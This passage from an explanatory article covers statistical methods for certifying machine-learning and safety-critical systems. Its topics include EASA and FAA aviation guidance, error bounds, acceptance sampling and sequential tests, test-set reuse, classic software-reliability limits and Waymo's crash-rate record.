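EASA has since started turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents them as its response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as technology-neutral. Generalization bounds, by contrast, apply only to systems that learn from data.

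EASA has continued to develop its technical guidance separately. In June 2026, it released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The usual generalization bounds assume independent examples, so they do not directly apply to reinforcement learning.

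The request for bounds remains, but it is now split in two. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) compares the objectives in Issue 02 with a newer set, evidently that of Proposed Issue 03. LM-04 has become an a priori objective, S-LM-06, on what a developer can guarantee in advance, and an a posteriori objective, SU-LM-14, on what the developer can verify on the finished model. SU-LM-14 also incorporates the old LM-14.

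According to the same paper, bounds from learning theory are still too loose to meet the a priori objective for large networks. Under Issue 02, a developer could meet LM-04 with a bound from test results. If the new a priori objective does not allow this, the split could make approval harder, because the developer of a large network may have no way to meet that objective.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* proposes to meet the a posteriori objective by dividing the input space into a finite grid and checking the network at every point instead of sampling. This leaves no unseen inputs on the grid to generalize to. The method is feasible for a system with few inputs. Five inputs with 50 possible values each give about 313 million combinations, which a computer can check. But a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has far too many possible versions to check, a number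 with over 3,000 digits.

EASA does not generally expect exhaustive checks. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes the agency's aim as keeping uncertainty within managed limits, because a learning system has too many possible inputs to verify them all. The draft also allows "shadow operations", in which a developer runs a system to collect real-world data. If the system's advice has no effect on the flight, these operations could supply the new cases from real use that a held-out test needs. The data would be less representative for a system that will later control the aircraft, because its actions will change the situations it meets.

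The draft also includes credit for a "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. An applicant could not show this benefit with a generalization bound alone, because the bound does not measure how safe operations are without the system.

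In September 2026, EASA (2026) presented its approach to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. It suggested that the authorities ask applicants how they verify that a model performs well enough and meets "generalisation and robustness properties", but it did not suggest a number.

### The American approach and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual products instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, describe the agency's approach to a Collins system that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. In this system, a small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs more computing power. Collins chose it partly because it is a level D function and the pilot makes the decision.

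Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, the conditions in which it should operate, its training data and its test results. The two then agreed on what evidence would be enough for approval. The network got no exemption from the usual requirements.

Based on discussions with companies, the FAA has listed properties that applicants should use to write requirements for each system, including the expected error of the model's predictions and a quantitative level of confidence in its output. Applicants must then show that the *deployed* system meets these requirements. They can estimate the expected error directly by testing the model on new cases.

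The same difference has caused friction over a joint industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little on evaluating the finished product. EASA has mainly worried that the standard won't be ready in time for the agency's own rules. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the committee planned a first release for mid-2026 that would cover only levels C and D, because its members could not agree on guidance for A and B.

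Bezzecchi and colleagues read EASA's LM-04 as a request for extensive testing and theoretical analysis to show that the model "will not fail under new inputs". No generalization bound can show that, because even a very tight one limits only how often a model fails on average.

### From an error bound to a hazard rate

An average failure rate can still be useful if the rest of the system can tolerate some errors. Safety engineers sometimes set a *tolerable hazard rate*, the highest acceptable rate of a dangerous situation, usually per hour. In 2020, Hermann Kaindl and Stefan Kramer proposed using generalization error bounds to calculate the probability of a hazard and comparing the result with this rate, so the error bound would no longer have to meet the safety target alone.

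Take an invented system that looks for obstacles on the runway during landing. Suppose the tolerable hazard rate is 1 in 100,000 flight hours, and engineers reserve half of it for other causes, such as a broken camera. With one landing per flight hour, the network's share is 5 hazards per million landings. If an independent monitor catches 99% of the network's dangerous errors, the network can make such an error in 1 of every 2,000 landings:

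0.0005 errors per landing × 0.01 missed by the monitor = 0.000005 hazards per landing.

Showing this at 95% confidence takes 5,990 test landings without a dangerous error. Without the monitor, it would take about 600,000. A bound from training data would take about 10 million landings without an error, even for an update as small as the one for mathematics problems.

The calculation fits EASA's existing guidance, which tells applicants to pass their test results on to the safety assessment. But it departs from normal practice for software, where aviation engineers generally do not assign a failure rate to errors and instead use the assurance level to determine how rigorous development has to be. The hazard calculation would be valid only if several conditions held.

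The bound has to cover only dangerous errors, such as a missed vehicle on the runway. If it also covers false alarms, they quickly use up the allowed error rate.

The choice of what to count as one case matters just as much. The independent cases are the landings rather than the pictures taken during them, because consecutive pictures show almost the same scene, and a network that misses a vehicle in one will often miss it in the next. A camera that takes ten pictures a second during the last minute of a landing produces 600 pictures. A developer who treated each picture as an independent case would count 6,000 cases after ten landings, and might conclude that ten landings were enough.

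The monitor's 99% detection rate has to hold *for the cases in which the network fails*. Suppose that 20% of the network's dangerous errors happen in fog, and that the monitor misses half of those and 1% of the rest. It would then miss 10.8% of all dangerous errors, and the hazard rate would be almost 11 times the planned rate. Testing the monitor on ordinary landings would not reveal this, and a good network makes so few errors that collecting enough of them for a proper test may be hard.

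The mix of landings also has to match real use, so a result averaged over all airlines may not hold for one that flies mainly to foggy airports.

Finally, the safety assessment has to account for the chance that a bound is wrong. If an aircraft has five learned components, each with a bound at 95% confidence, the probability that all five procedures give true bounds could be as low as 75%. Raising the confidence of each bound to 99% brings that probability to at least 95%, but requires about 54% more clean test cases per component.

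## Tests on fresh random samples

A model's size does not affect the error bound from a test on new cases, because nobody used those cases to choose the model. Once training ends, the model has a fixed failure rate on the operating distribution, so each new case drawn at random from that distribution is like a toss of the same biased coin. To calculate the bound, the tester only needs to know the number of cases and failures. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio prove such a guarantee in *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), and it holds even for networks large enough to memorize their training data.

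### Which formula to use

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, is the usual formula in learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For 10,000 cases at 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. The formula also works when each case gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail.

If each case either passes or fails, the exact binomial limit is tighter. It is the highest failure rate at which a result this good would have a 5% chance. When there are no failures, it is almost the same as the rule of three.

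| Failures in 10,000 cases | Upper limit from Hoeffding | Exact binomial upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1.32% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 2.22% | 1.18% |
| 5,000 | 51.22% | 50.83% |

The two limits nearly agree when half the cases fail, but when none fail, Hoeffding's is 40 times higher. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million cases without a failure using Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 29,956 using the exact limit. A regulator concerned with rare failures should therefore use the exact limit.

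The normal approximation goes wrong in the opposite direction. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses it for large samples, with a margin proportional to the square root of the observed failure rate. If no case fails, the margin is zero, even if only one case was tested.

### The Austrian proposal

Some researchers want tests of this kind to be the core of AI certification in Europe. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticized the draft of the EU's AI Act for demanding a huge volume of documentation without setting any testable level of quality. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, a company that certifies AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. They propose three requirements:

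- a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for someone to draw random cases from it
- minimum performance requirements based on an analysis of the risks
- a statistical test of those requirements on independent random cases.

Nessler and colleagues define the domain by describing how to collect one random case at a time, because nobody can write a formula for the probability of every possible X-ray image. The description includes details such as the type of X-ray machine, and two well-informed outsiders should understand it the same way.

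They argue that risk analysts in ordinary engineering treat the likelihood of a failure as given. For a trained model, they say, the analysts should instead decide what likelihood is acceptable, and the developer should train and test the model to meet it.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) turns the proposal into TÜV AUSTRIA's audit method and shows why the definition has to include the sampling procedure. Suppose a system looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% are red. If the system is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one, its accuracy is 80% in a simple random sample but 50% in a sample with equal numbers of each color.

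If existing test cases are in the wrong proportions, testers can sometimes reweight them, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* suggests. Suppose half the test cases are at night, where 2% fail, and half are in daylight, where 0.1% fail. The raw failure rate is 1.05%. If only 10% of real use is at night, the reweighted rate is 0.29%. This works only if the night and daylight test cases are each a random sample of real cases in those conditions.

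### Fixed test sets and other disputes

Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification. Public benchmarks are useful for comparing research methods, but once a commercial certificate depends on one, information about its cases will leak into training. They want testers to draw the cases after training. The mathematics requires only that the cases have no influence on the model, so a sample drawn earlier and locked away would be equally valid, but an auditor can more easily check one drawn afterwards.

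They also oppose rules requiring representative training data. Developers may have good reason to include extra examples of rare cases, and even a perfectly representative training set does not guarantee a fair model. Only a test of the finished model can show whether it meets the requirement.

The proposal requires a random sample, and *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) disputes that one can be drawn for images. It argues that collected images will differ greatly from a random sample no matter how many factors the collectors control for. This is a strong objection to a test on "pictures of pedestrians", since no list of all such pictures exists. It is much weaker for a factory that can randomly select parts from its own production line, or a hospital that can randomly select incoming scans.

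Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly suits systems that stay the same after testing. They also acknowledge that, for a chatbot, it can measure the answers to typical first prompts but not the harmful answers a user could get by deliberately searching for them.

### What Europe has done since

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025), a study of AI that inspects high-risk medical devices during manufacture, points out that the law requires representative data but sets no quantitative thresholds. It adds that manufacturers can already validate high-risk inspections with a zero-failure test, for example at 95% confidence and 99% reliability. This test requires 299 cases with no failures and would fit the new law.

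Several later proposals address this gap. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate that outsiders can check by repeating the published sampling procedure. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) requires the provider to declare and justify a minimum pass rate, which must also meet a minimum for the field. Its formula compares the measured pass rate directly with the declared one. Unless the tester adds a margin for sampling error, a system whose true pass rate is just below the required rate would pass almost half the time.

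European standards may eventually settle how to test. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for specifications on accuracy and robustness, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*. In October 2025, the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

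A standard on quality management became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Work on the part covering accuracy is further behind, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, gives its start date as 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned document as covering requirements and guidance for all sectors. A document that general is unlikely to set a maximum failure rate for any particular product.

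### A certification test from start to finish

Schweighofer and colleagues give an example in which the required accuracy is 90% and a system gets 94 of 100 cases right. The system does not pass, because one with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least this well 11.7% of the time. If it gets 188 of 200 right, which is also 94%, that probability falls to 3.2% and the system passes.

But a system whose true accuracy is 94% would pass the 200-case test less than 60% of the time. A larger sample can reduce both false approvals and false rejections. Factories have long used this fact in *acceptance sampling*, where they accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting a random part of it. Schweighofer and colleagues write that a tester cannot control both kinds of error at the same time, but that is true only when the number of cases is fixed.

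In a hypothetical factory, a camera system checks brake discs for cracks. The harm is a cracked disc that the system passes as sound, and the regulator allows the system to miss at most 1% of cracked discs. The operating distribution is the mix of cracked discs that the factory produces.

The regulator wants a system at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing. The developer believes its system misses 0.25% of cracked discs, and wants at least a 90% chance of passing if that is true. For each number of misses the test might allow, the tester finds the smallest sample that satisfies the regulator and calculates the developer's chance of passing.

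| Misses allowed | Cracked discs needed | Chance that a system missing 0.25% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 47% |
| 1 | 473 | 67% |
| 2 | 628 | 79% |
| 3 | 773 | 87% |
| 4 | 913 | 92% |

The smallest plan that satisfies both sides uses 913 cracked discs and allows four misses. A system that misses 2% of cracks, twice the limit, would pass about once in 16,000 tests. A system that misses 0.5% would pass 52% of the time, so its developer should ask for a larger test.

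If 1 disc in 200 is cracked, the tester has to inspect about 183,000 discs to find 913 cracked ones, using a slower and more reliable method than the camera system. This could easily be the most expensive part of the test.

Suppose the camera system then misses three cracks. It passes, because the exact binomial upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.85% at 95% confidence. If it misses five, it fails, although its observed miss rate is only 0.55%. The failure shows only that the evidence is too weak to approve the system, whose true miss rate may still be within the 1% limit.

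Real products usually have several requirements, and each extra test is another chance for an error. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore recommend making each test stricter, for example by dividing the allowed 5% by the number of tests. This correction is necessary if the certificate lists separate claims and the regulator wants all of them to be true, but not if the regulator approves only systems that pass every test. In that case, a system that breaks a requirement has at most a 5% chance of being approved, because it would have to pass the test for that requirement.

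A good system is more likely to fail when it must pass several tests instead of one. If it has a 92% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only about a 66% chance of passing all five.

### Stopping early

The factory may not need to test all 913 discs. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets inspectors check the evidence after each item and stop once it is strong enough.

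For the brake discs, the tester uses a score to compare the possibility that the system misses 0.25% of cracks with the possibility that it misses 1%. The score starts at 1. Each time the system catches a crack, the tester multiplies the score by 0.9975/0.99, or about 1.0076. Each time the system misses one, the tester multiplies the score by 0.25/1, or 0.25. The system passes when the score reaches 20.

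At a true miss rate of 1%, the score stays the same on average from one disc to the next:

0.99 × (0.9975/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.25 = 1.

The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who makes fair bets and can't borrow. Someone who starts with $1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. Likewise, a system at the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, no matter how long the developer continues the test. For a worse system, the bets are unfavorable and the chance is smaller.

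A system that misses nothing passes after 397 discs, and each miss adds about 185. The developer's system would need about 740 discs on average, compared with 913 in the fixed plan, but a system with four misses would need 1,136.

The tester can also stop and reject the system if the score falls to 0.1. A system that misses 0.25% of cracks then has at most a 10% chance of being rejected, by the same argument with the two explanations reversed. The test would reject a system that misses 2% of cracks after fewer than 200 discs on average.

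These error limits hold only if the tester fixes the scoring rule before seeing the results.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction can work with fewer cases, but its guarantee is weaker. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a system that warns drivers when another car is about to come too close. Software predicts how the traffic will move and gives the situation a safety score. The designers have to decide how low the score must be to trigger a warning.

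They collect recorded situations that became dangerous and look at the scores the software gave them. Suppose they have 30 examples and want the system to miss at most 5% of dangerous situations. Their rule then gives a warning unless a new situation looks safer than all 30.

The guarantee assumes that the new dangerous situation is *exchangeable* with the examples, meaning that every order of the 31 situations is equally likely. The new one then has a 1-in-31 chance of looking the safest, so the chance of a missed warning is about 3.2%.

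However, this figure is an average over all the sets of 30 examples the designers might have collected. With an unlucky set, the system will miss far more. If the examples are independent, the chance that the finished system misses more than 5% of dangerous situations is 0.95^30, or 21%. With 59 examples and the same rule, this chance falls below 5%, which gives the designers a PAC guarantee.

Luo and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate that a PAC guarantee needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², which would be about 600 here. The exact calculation gives about 3/ε at 95% confidence. The conformal method needs slightly more than 1/ε, so it reduces the number of examples by at most a factor of about three. For a limit of 1 missed warning in 10,000, it would need about 10,000 dangerous examples instead of 29,956.

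| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumption | Dangerous examples for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | The system's miss rate is below the limit, at 95% confidence | Independent cases from one distribution | 600 |
| Exact binomial test | The same | The same | 59 |
| Conformal warning rule | The chance of missing the next danger is below the limit, on average over possible sets of examples | The next case is exchangeable with the examples | About 30 |

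The conformal assumption is weaker, which can be an advantage. Moments from one drive depend on one another, but each may still be exchangeable with examples from other drives. Luo and colleagues point out that this guarantee may be enough for one driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. It is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because many warnings could fail together. A regulator has a similar problem, because a manufacturer may put the same unlucky threshold into every car.

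*Risk control* methods choose a system's settings so that its average loss stays below a limit. Some, like the conformal rule, guarantee this only on average, while others guarantee it with high probability.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, combine a high-probability guarantee with a gambling score like the one in the brake-disc test. Their program sends each question to either a cheap language model or a slower "thinking" model. It starts by sending every question to the thinking model and sends more to the cheap one only as evidence builds up. The paper proves that if the questions are independent and come from one distribution, then with a chosen probability the loss stays below its limit *at all times*.

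One experiment allowed a loss of 8% at 90% confidence. The program stayed within the limit while sending only 19% of the questions to the thinking model. In a separate experiment with the same settings but different questions, a version of the method based on Hoeffding's inequality sent nearly all questions to the thinking model. The paper's own program sent 47% on one of the question sets.

Yu and colleagues also tested their method on questions that got harder over time. It adapted, while a competing method that set its threshold once, on easier questions, exceeded its limit. For changing data, however, their proof covers a weighted average of the risk so far, not the risk on the next question. The proof also requires a more cautious rule than the one they recommend in practice, which they support with good experimental results.

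The "loss" measures how far a model's answers differ from the thinking model's, so it is zero when both give the same dangerous answer. A regulator would still need separate evidence about how often the thinking model gives dangerous answers.

### Choosing the best of many models

The guarantee can fail if a developer tests many models on the same cases and submits the one that scores best. Suppose 100 versions are all exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If they tend to fail on different cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%.

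The union bound can correct for this, and the number of test cases required grows slowly with the number of candidate models. Kawaguchi and colleagues calculate that 10,000 test cases are enough to compare one billion candidates with a margin of 6.94 percentage points at 90% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality with the same correction gives a margin of about 3.4 points. To show at 95% confidence that a model meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, a test with no failures needs 29,956 cases for a single model and about 237,000 for a billion candidates.

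The list of candidates must not depend on the test cases. Kawaguchi and colleagues explain that if the developer uses test results to decide what to try next, the list has to include every model the search could have reached. This can be vastly more than the number it tried.

### Reusing the test set

In an invented example, a developer has a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and can see only the total score, not the right answers. The developer submits 1,000 sheets of random answers, which score slightly above or below 50%. The developer then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and builds a final sheet from the majority answer to each question.

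The final sheet will score about 60%, although the developer knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions. Each total score revealed a little about the answers, and the majority vote combined this information.

Each of the 1,000 scores led to a choice between keeping a sheet and reversing it, so the search could have ended with any of 2^1,000 combinations. Correcting for all of them gives a margin of 18.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is valid but not very useful. Counting only the 1,001 sheets the developer submitted gives a margin of 2.2 points, which is clearly wrong here because it ignores the other possible combinations.

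In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to get more use out of a test set by limiting what developers learn from it. A program compares the model's results on the training data and the test set. If the two results are close, the developer sees only the training result. Otherwise, the developer sees the test result with random noise added.

For certification, a simpler solution is for the regulator to keep the cases secret and announce only whether a system passed. A developer who keeps trying until something passes then learns only that each earlier attempt failed, so 100 attempts lead to at most 100 candidate systems. The 76,000 cases that allow a choice among 100 versions at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would therefore also support 100 attempts at a secret test. The objection to fixed test sets is strongest when developers can see the cases or detailed scores.

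### Cases that depend on one another

Test cases can also be related to the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues describe an early version of a well-known pneumonia detector that used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its developers split the images at random, so X-rays of the same patient ended up in both the training and validation data. The model could recognize features of individual patients, and its results got worse when the developers later kept each patient's images in a single set.

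Even when test cases have no connection to the training data, they may be variants of one another. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the correction that Kaur applies roughly halves the value of a test, but larger and more closely related families cost far more. Suppose a tester writes 100 basic prompts for a chatbot and makes 100 variants of each, for a total of 10,000. If the correlation between failures within a family is 0.5, the effective sample size is

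10,000 / (1 + (100 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 198.

The 10,000 prompts provide only about as much information as 198 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.5%. A tester who treated them as independent would calculate 0.03%. Adding new families of prompts provides much more information than writing more variants. With 1,000 variants of each prompt, the total would rise to 100,000, but they would provide only about as much information as 200 independent ones.

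The tester also has to know the correlation, and a test without failures cannot show whether failures cluster. The cautious choice is to count each family as one case. If the tester drew the 100 families at random from real use, a test without failures then supports an upper limit of about 3%.

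## Records of failure-free operation

Everyday use of a system provides test cases from the real operating distribution, so nobody has to define that distribution or draw a sample from it. However, gathering enough of them takes a long time when the permitted failure rate is very low.

The best-known example is civil aviation's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10^−9 per hour) for an aircraft system. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one system. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about a century to accumulate those hours.

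The target is not excessively strict. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if a system installed on 1,000 aircraft only just meets this target, there is about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years; an airliner has many such systems.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no existing method could show, before complex software went into use, that its failure rate was this low. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the average wait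 would be 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

Testing faster than real time helps if the system rarely has to act. If it receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to about 16 months. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so the same test speed saves no time. Computers have since become much faster, which makes very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct.

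Developers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take more than 300,000 years to show up. Frequent faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

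A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. Suppose each version is wrong once in a million runs and the program runs every second. If the versions fail independently, two will be wrong together about once in 93 million hours. If they always fail on the same inputs, the system fails about once in 280 hours, as often as a single version would.

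John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. They found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so different teams tend to get the same ones wrong. Showing that three versions rarely fail together would take as much testing as the original task of showing that the whole system rarely fails.

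These arguments leave room for numerical reliability claims about some software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that even their supporters credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that testers can demonstrate, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. They had proposed none, because what testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

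According to the 1993 paper, British nuclear guidance set such a limit by never letting safety assessors assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A test of 29,956 demands without a failure can support a claim at that level. A plant that needs more safety must get it from separate protective equipment.

### Approving the process

Aviation regulators kept the target for aircraft systems but exempted software from it. Littlewood and Strigini note that the American version applied "excluding software faults". They quote the industry's software standard, DO-178, which explained that no existing method of estimating the probability of software errors could be trusted enough for certification. Daniels and Tudor quote a later passage that gives the same reason for offering no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data. Aviation engineers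 therefore rely on assurance levels instead of assigning the finished software a probability of failure.

The FAA does something similar for some physical equipment. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts certain evacuation equipment from the usual probability analysis because too many different events can lead to an evacuation. The agency instead accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

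Littlewood and Strigini objected to this treatment of software. They paraphrased the policy as requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody can prove that the software meets that rate. A careful process probably reduces faults, but they found little hard evidence of how much. In 2011 they added that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what failure rate to expect from software built by its recommended methods.

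Some defenders of the policy cite Littlewood and Strigini, reasoning that a regulator should not demand a number nobody can demonstrate. Both researchers reject this use of their work. If the evidence supports only limited confidence, they want engineers to state how much, so that the decision to accept the remaining risk is openly political. The defenders' position is also harder to extend to neural networks, because engineers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements.

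### Adding earlier knowledge to the record

Engineers usually know something about a system before it goes into use. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with an operating record, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution. When failures are few, the details of that prior can largely determine the result.

Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and others developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid inventing those details. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend. The method then uses the prior least favorable to the system among all those that fit these beliefs.

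Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars. The assessor supplies three things:

- an engineering goal ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers
- the probability θ, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal
- a lowest believable failure rate, since even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tire.

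Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the death rate per mile is below a limit p, which is higher than ε. If the car has driven n miles without a death, the least favorable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. The probability that the car meets the limit is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n).

For example, if p is the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of that, these distances bring the probability to 95%.

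| Prior probability that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The ordinary calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million miles. Strong prior confidence therefore reduces the required mileage by three quarters, while an assessor who starts out doubtful needs more than 275 million miles.

The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, experience with similar systems, and checks of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car. Experience alone would be hard to use. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor with no other knowledge would need to see eight similar projects succeed to be 90% confident in the ninth. Showing that just one of those earlier cars met the goal would take more than 27 billion miles without a death. The safety subsystem is more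 promising because it may not need machine learning, and engineers could then verify it by conventional methods.

A single death can also eliminate the reduction in required miles. With θ at 90% and a lowest believable rate of 10^−15 per mile, which Zhao and colleagues mention as a possible value, the formula for one failure requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with about 435 million under the ordinary calculation. Under the least favorable prior here, any car that meets the goal is so nearly perfect that a death would be almost impossible, so one death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

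### How far a car has to drive

A 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the figure of 275 million miles well known. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, that is how far driverless cars must go without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

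At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. This is true of deaths, since human drivers would cause only about 0.1 deaths in that distance. But it is too pessimistic about injuries, which are much more common. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate at least as low.

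Developers also looked for evidence in *disengagements*, the moments when a human test driver takes over from the software. These had the advantage of being frequent. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but warn against basing safety decisions on it.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost as far as the RAND calculation requires. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

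| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These differences are too large to be explained by chance. The percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance, and to 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with 58. Even with so few serious crashes, the upper limit on Waymo's rate at 95% confidence is less than one seventh of the human rate.

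Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, but the crash data come from reports that federal regulators require, and anyone can download them. The method also went through peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covered 56.7 million miles. That study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

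The injury result depends on an adjustment for crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injuries would be about 74%. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without such a correction, and it isn't affected by Waymo's cars sometimes travelling with nobody inside to be hurt.

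Insurance claims provide a separate check. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reduction was still 90% relative to people driving recent models.

The record therefore settles the question for injuries, including serious ones, on the kinds of streets where these cars have driven, but not for deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national average, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If none of Waymo's three most serious crashes was fatal, the upper limit on its rate would be 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, practically the same as the human death rate of 1.09. If one was fatal, the limit would be 1.75.

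The mileage is also a poor guide to failures that could affect the whole fleet at once. Suppose a power cut turned off every traffic light in a city and the cars all made the same mistake. The relevant sample size would be the number of such power cuts, which is tiny, however many millions of miles the cars had driven on ordinary days.

### What the total can hide

The RAND calculation assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo has changed its software repeatedly during those 271.3 million miles, and it combines all the versions because dividing the data would leave too little for each one. But one version can perform badly without the average showing it. If one version had driven 2% of the miles and was no safer than a human driver, the overall reduction could still be 82%, provided the other versions achieved 84%.

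A new version also starts with almost no record of its own. After 5 million miles, a version as safe as the average so far would have had three or four injury crashes, already clearly fewer than the 19 for human drivers. Human drivers would have had only about one crash with a serious injury or death over that distance, so having no such crashes would be little evidence that the new version is safer.

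*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence from one software version to the next if the assessor can justify assumptions about whether the change was an improvement. Waymo assesses each new version before release. It uses its crash record later to check whether those assessments work, not to approve new software.

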